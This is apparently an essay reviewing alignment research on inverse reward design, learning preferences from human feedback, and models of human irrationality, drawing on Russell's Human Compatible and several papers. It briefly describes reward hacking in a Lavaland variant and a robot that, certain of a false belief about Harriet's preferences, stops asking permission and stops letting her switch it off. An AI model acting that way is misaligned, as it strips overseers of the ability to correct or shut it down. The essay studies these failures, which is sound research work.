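The experiments took place on a grid called Lavaland and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass.

In the easier version, the robots had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava. The robot that inferred the reward and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than the one that took the proxy literally. It also did better in a variant about reward hacking, where a robot collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. In that variant, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A proxy based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected.

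In the harder version, the robot had no lava reading. Each square produced a list of 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers supplied it in two ways:

- They fitted a linear formula to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The results were much like those of the easier version.
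- They trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels. Every method did worse here. The classifier had to call lava something, and on most maps there was a fair chance that it would call at least one square of it a target. The inferring robot also had to reason about behaviour planned on those labels, which made its uncertainty harder to recover.

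The experiments support distrusting a proxy outside its training environment. They provide little evidence about the exponential model of the designer, because no designer in them chose a proxy that way. In the easier version, the researchers picked proxies uniformly at random, as a designer with a coefficient of 0 would. In the harder version, they set the proxy themselves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They noted that their error model implies independent errors, and left systematic biases and studies with people for later work. Their rewards were linear, and the method had to solve a full planning problem repeatedly. They also pointed out that a robot that avoids anything new will avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and expected that it could use its uncertainty better by asking the designer follow-up questions.

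### Several proxies, and questions about them

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) used reward functions written by people. Tuning one reward function for several environments is frustrating, because a change that improves behavior in one environment often worsens it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment, then used the inverse reward design model to combine them.

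Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people for a grid task and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot's path matched one on the screen. Averaged over the two tasks, writing a separate proxy for each environment took 51% less time than writing a single proxy for all of them, and the resulting behaviour lost 70% less reward in new environments. The advantage in the grid task held even when they applied the same inference to the single proxy. Separate proxies helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and made little difference when it contained two or all five.

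Modeling the designer as noisy matters here because proxies written separately can contradict each other about the same trade-off, and there might be no reward function that fits them all if the designer is assumed to be faultless. The robot also planned with the average of its posterior instead of the worst case, so the exact probabilities affected its plans. However, the study compared ways of writing rewards and did not test the exponential rule against other error models. Participants were also copying a path they could see, so they could not be wrong about what they wanted. As with any repeated mistake under the exponential rule, if a designer undervalued the vase in every environment, each proxy would count as separate evidence for that wrong value.

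*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking the designer follow-up questions. A finished proxy shows which behaviour is best in training, but not how the designer ranks the rest. In the paper's example, Alice tunes a flight-booking assistant until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The assistant could instead ask her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and another that would book an $8 daytime flight. Choosing the second shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. Short questions also make Z easy to compute, since it covers only the few options offered.

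In simulations, small questions chosen at random outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. The simulated designer answered by the exponential rule with a coefficient of 0.5, and the robot assumed the same rule and coefficient, so the results cover only the case where its model of the person is right. Mindermann and colleagues warned that the coefficient may need tuning for real uses. They also confirmed that questions about training behaviour can't help with lava, for which the designer would need to add new training environments.

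### One rule for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the model to almost anything a person does around a robot. The robot needs a set of options the person could have chosen and the robot behaviour each one stands for. It then applies the exponential rule to the value of those behaviours. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen "stop here" over "carry on as planned". A written proxy is a choice among reward functions, each standing for the training behaviour it would produce. Demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions can also be treated as choices. The robot can combine all this evidence by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate coefficient for each kind.

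They also gave an argument for the exponential form, which the off-switch paper had not. Suppose all we know about a person is how far her choices fall short of the best option on average. The exponential rule has the highest entropy of all the choice rules with that average shortfall, and Ziebart and colleagues used the same criterion for paths. This is a good reason to start with the rule when we know nothing else about someone's mistakes, but a weaker reason to keep it once we know she makes particular ones, because the argument assumes we know only the average shortfall. Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand. The robot may also be wrong about which options the person was considering.

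The simplest case in their scheme is a choice between two behaviours, where the rule becomes the logistic function of the off-switch game. Comparisons like this are now a standard way to train language models. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly fit a neural network to predict which of two alternatives a person will choose, then derive a reward function from its predictions. If the network uses the logistic rule with a given coefficient, how often people choose one reply over another determines the difference between the two rewards.

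The resulting reward function is also a proxy, and a system that simply maximises it is like the Lavaland robot that takes its reward function literally. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed proxy will cause catastrophic outcomes unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. As in Lavaland, the problem doesn't depend on human error, because even faultless comparisons provide limited information. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others, which leaves a system little room to generalise from what it has been taught. One remedy they suggest is to let the system keep learning what people want while it works, including by asking them about outcomes it is unsure of.

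## Human Compatible: Russell's answer to human irrationality

The Berkeley papers of 2016 and 2017 modelled human error as random slips, and "Inverse Reward Design" left systematic mistakes for later work. Russell discusses such mistakes in *Human Compatible*, his book for general readers, and never presents random error as an adequate account of people. On page 189 of the 2019 Viking edition, he compares the rational human in his theorems to the perfectly rigid beam that structural engineers assume at the start of a calculation. Engineers later replace that assumption with more realistic ones. Russell thinks his assumption is probably much worse than theirs. He writes that the insights from the theorems survive "a certain degree of randomness in human behavior", but that it is far from clear what happens once the complexities of real people are included.

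Russell is more narrowly confident that the link between a machine's deference and its uncertainty about human preferences will hold in more elaborate models (p. 200). The general formula for the off-switch game partly supports this, since the link fails only for people who tend to approve worse actions more readily than better ones, or whose answers don't depend on the action's value.

### A losing move in Go

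Russell's main example of irrationality is the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to the program AlphaGo. Lee played one or more moves that guaranteed he would lose, and AlphaGo could detect at least some of them. A machine that assumed he was rational would infer that he wanted to lose. Russell concludes that Lee wanted to win but could not compute the right move, so a machine "cannot assume he is rational" (p. 233) and needs some information about the thinking behind his behaviour.

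Everyone is in Lee's position, because a human life involves about twenty trillion choices of how to move a muscle. Russell imagines a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest in existence, listing every possible sequence of English words. After a year it would have reached sequences of eleven words (p. 232).

Russell uses the example to argue against perfect rationality, but it also fits the noise model poorly. Under the exponential rule, mistakes are rarer when they lose more value, and no mistake in Go loses more than turning a won game into a lost one. Suppose a player's coefficient gives him a 99% chance of finding the winning move when the only alternative loses. Under the rule, that chance is the same for an obvious capture and for a move whose point appears thirty turns later, because the difference in value is the same. Lee's mistake came from the difficulty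 of the position, which the rule leaves out.

The rule is also wrong about how he plays after the mistake. Every move now loses against perfect play, so all the options have equal value and the rule predicts that he will choose among them at random, which no professional does.

Over a whole game, mistakes may do little to mislead a robot about what Lee wants. If it starts with even odds on whether he wants to win, one decisive mistake makes the odds 99 to 1 that he wants to lose, and one decisive success makes them even again. A strong player has more successes than mistakes, so the robot still concludes that he wants to win. But it would draw the wrong conclusion about what someone wants if they faced the same hard decision every year, such as a choice between two insurance policies, and usually chose wrongly.

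In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell uses chess to make the same argument and concludes that a machine must take into account "the actual cognitive mechanisms of humans". In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that researchers can extend the assistance game to imperfectly rational people and cites the off-switch paper.

Cognitive scientists have an alternative to treating cases like Lee's as random noise. In *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) describes "resource rationality", which is closely related to an earlier idea of Russell's. It models a person as deciding in the way that best balances good outcomes against the time and effort of thinking. Such a person makes more mistakes when thinking takes more time and effort, and some of her mistakes are biased in one direction.

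Suppose a swimmer judges the risk of going into the sea by imagining a few possible outcomes. If she imagines each outcome as often as it really happens, she will almost always leave out shark attacks, and when she does include one, it will dominate her estimate. Her estimates vary least if she imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its stakes. But she then imagines shark attacks too often and overestimates the danger. A robot that expected only random errors would conclude that she dislikes swimming.

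The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that limited calculation doesn't explain why people eat too much sugar and fat even though they know it is bad for them. Griffiths agreed that his approach doesn't account for every kind of bad decision.

### Routines, emotions and unknown tastes

People also depart from rationality, Russell writes, because they act inside nested routines and at any moment consider only the options that belong to the current one. While typing a sentence, he can choose how to finish it, but it doesn't occur to him to burn down the house and claim the insurance (pp. 233–234). Some of the options he never considers might be better than what he is doing. A robot that assumed he had rejected them all would learn preferences he doesn't have.

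Emotion can also drive an action. Harriet, the human in Russell's examples, slaps a difficult ten-year-old called Alice and may regret it at once. A robot should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control rather than infer that Harriet enjoys hurting the child. But her feelings are also evidence of what she wants. In another example, she is angry when Alice won't do her homework, because she badly wants Alice to have a better chance in life than she had herself (pp. 234–235). The noise model can get this case backwards, since it predicts the fewest mistakes where a person cares most.

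People can also be wrong about what they like. Russell had never tried durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, and did not know whether he would like it. Harriet might be sure she would hate it, avoid it for years, and then love it when someone slips a piece into her fruit salad (p. 237). A robot that expects only random errors would treat each refusal as further evidence that she dislikes the taste.

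Sometimes it is unclear whether people are making a mistake. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. They also did a longer version, with the same 60 seconds followed by 30 more in water one degree warmer. When asked which they would repeat, the great majority chose the longer one. If discomfort adds up over time, they chose the worse option. The exponential rule cannot explain this, because it always makes the better of two options more likely. But people may just prefer a better ending, and Russell points out that no law requires them to value an experience by adding up its moments (pp. 239–240).

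### Many explanations for the same moves

Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether behaviour alone could settle a question like this. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns her wants into actions. They assumed an observer that already knows how her world works and can predict what she will do in every situation. The observer only has to work out which reward function and planner produced the behaviour.

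Without further assumptions, any reward function fits a person's behaviour, because the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. So whatever a machine does for the person, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper is about why this fails. In the case of Lee Sedol, at least three explanations fit every move:

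- He wanted to win and sometimes misread the board.
- He wanted to play exactly the moves he played, and did so perfectly.
- He wanted to avoid exactly those moves, and always chose the one he wanted least.

Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a few lines to that program gives the perfectly rational Lee, with a reward of 1 for whatever move he makes, 0 for every other move, and a planner that picks the move with the highest reward. The same lines with the signs reversed give the perverse Lee, so both explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.

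The same behaviour also fits a reversed version of the sensible explanation, in which all the rewards are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever rewards it receives. The two programs are nearly the same length, so an observer can't even use simplicity to determine whether Lee wanted to win or to lose.

These results assume a programming language in which such conversions are short. Mindermann and Armstrong also argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the perverse ones. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the values people report can change with the order of the questions.

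The noise model avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance as the exponential rule with a given coefficient. A person's behaviour might show that the rule is wrong, for instance if she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. But if the rule fits her behaviour, the perverse explanations fit it too. Mindermann and Armstrong thought the noise model assumed too much, because it leaves out bias, and that a preference for simple explanations assumed too little. They proposed looking for a small set of "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as roughly rational.

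Russell's notes on irrationality don't cite the theorem, but on page 233 he points out that people do learn one another's values, with a little help from biology, so learning them seems possible. People can use their own minds as a model. A child can reason that she would act as her mother does if she wanted a certain thing, so her mother must want it. Machines don't have this advantage, and Russell thought they were unlikely to get a complete model of human thinking soon. He suggested studying the main ways in which people depart from rationality and learning preferences from behaviour that shows those departures.

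Mindermann and Armstrong agreed that people judge each other's preferences and often reach the same verdict. They took this to mean that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The child's assumption that her mother thinks as she does is a good example, so their position is compatible with Russell's. Russell's point gives a reason for hope, but it doesn't settle which assumptions an engineer should build in. People who agree about each other's preferences may also be wrong, since they may share blind spots. Russell's own programme needs such assumptions from the start, because calling Lee's move a mistake presupposes that he wanted to win.

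### Learning how people make mistakes

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data. Its example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A model that treats the mistake as random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

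Their simulated people moved around a grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. There were six types:

- One was perfectly rational.
- One planned only a few steps ahead.
- One was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident.
- Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. One of them foresaw its own temptations and planned around them, while the other did not.

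Each type came in two versions, one without noise and one that chose by the exponential rule. A neural network served as the planner. The scores below are the share of the maximum reward a robot would collect by acting on the rewards it inferred. The averages for the two groups of six are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Robot's model of the person | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
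|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |

This is fairly good evidence for the noise model as a default. The assumption of noise lowered scores by 12 percentage points when there was none and raised them by 37 when there was some, even though most of the simulated people were also biased. The model did worse on particular biases. For the two noisy types that overvalued immediate rewards, it scored 77% and 75%, while the planner that was learned from known rewards scored 99% for both.

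However, the researchers had trained that planner on 7,000 examples that included the true rewards, and nobody can look up a real person's reward function. The other learned planner had no such examples. It started by imitating a perfectly rational agent and then adjusted to fit the behaviour. When Shah and colleagues removed that starting point, the average score fell from 86% to 3%. As Mindermann and Armstrong would predict, the data were of little use without an assumption about how rational people are.

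The neural network also planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect rationality, the average score for the types without noise rose to 96%, higher than with either learned planner, but the average for the types with noise was 48%. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases, and that machines would need something between learning everything from data and assuming a known list of biases.

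The task may have hidden some of the harm that biases do. Shah and colleagues suspected that a robot could often do well just by identifying the square where the person ended up and going there. A person's route could then be badly biased without misleading the robot about the destination.

### Becoming certain of something false

A robot in the off-switch game defers to Harriet because it is uncertain about her preferences, but it may become more certain as it learns. Russell describes two possible outcomes (pp. 200–201). If the robot initially gave some probability to Harriet's true preferences, it will eventually become certain of them, and she will have no reason to switch it off. If it ruled them out from the start, it can become certain of something false. It will then stop asking permission or letting her turn it off, like a machine with a fixed and mistaken goal.

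Russell's example returns to paperclips and staples. One of each is worth a dollar in total to Harriet. She values a paperclip at 12 cents, but the robot is sure that she values it at between 25 and 75. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses because she would be giving up 88 cents for 48. The robot thinks she has made a mistake, because even at 25 cents a paperclip she would gain 25 cents from the trade. At 30 cents she would gain 50, so refusing would be a worse mistake and therefore a less likely one. In a note on page 317, Russell uses the noise model to show that repeated refusals move the robot's estimate towards 25 cents.

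With the exponential rule and a temperature of 25 cents, she would refuse 27% of the time if a paperclip were worth 25 cents to her and 12% of the time if it were worth 30. After ten refusals, the odds are about 3,400 to 1 in favour of 25 cents over 30. Yet even if the value were 25 cents, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be only about two in a million. The robot misses this sign that its model may be wrong because it only compares the values it considers possible with one another. Milli and colleagues tried to catch a similar problem with their check for missing features.

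Russell's solution is for the robot to give some probability to every logically possible preference, including preferences about things nobody thought to list. Otherwise, a robot managing the climate might turn the sky orange to control sea levels slightly better. If Harriet's decisions make no sense given the preferences the robot knows about, it can infer that something else matters to her. Russell knew of no working robot that did this (p. 202). The noise model makes this inference harder, because the robot can always explain a puzzling decision as a mistake.

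Russell warns against ruling out possible preferences, but a robot can also rule out the kind of mistakes a person actually makes. If it allows only for random mistakes, it will become sure that Harriet dislikes durian, even if it initially ruled out none of her possible tastes.

Alex Turner, who had spent two summers working at CHAI, made a broader criticism in a review of the book, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019). He accepted that an outline of a research programme would have unsolved problems, but he worried that the approach needs several components to all be right enough, including the model of human mistakes. He preferred a machine that predicts how a person would rate each action after long thought and takes the one with the highest rating, because he expected it to fail more gently if its predictions were poor. A commenter replied that this machine would also need a model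 of the person and of what counts as thinking something over, so it might not be much safer.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much it matters when a robot has the wrong model of human mistakes. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked the robot's answer against it. In one set of tests, they generated 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, calculated the robot's posterior exactly, and scored it on how much probability it gave to the true reward function.

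They found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing and keeping the prior. On their scoring, this happens when the evidence leads the robot to assign the true reward function a lower probability than it did at the start. A robot that knew what kind of bias the person had did better than one using the noise model, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was. This is encouraging for Russell's plan to model the main departures from rationality, because it suggests that a rough description of them could be enough.

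Chan and colleagues also found that a robot can learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows how she goes wrong. With enough data, every kind of irrationality except the one based on loss aversion had this effect at some strength. Boltzmann noise was the third most informative, after optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. In a driving example, a rational driver takes the same path whether she prefers a high or a low speed, so the robot can't tell which she wants. But a short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if she prefers a high speed and stays in her lane if she prefers a low one.
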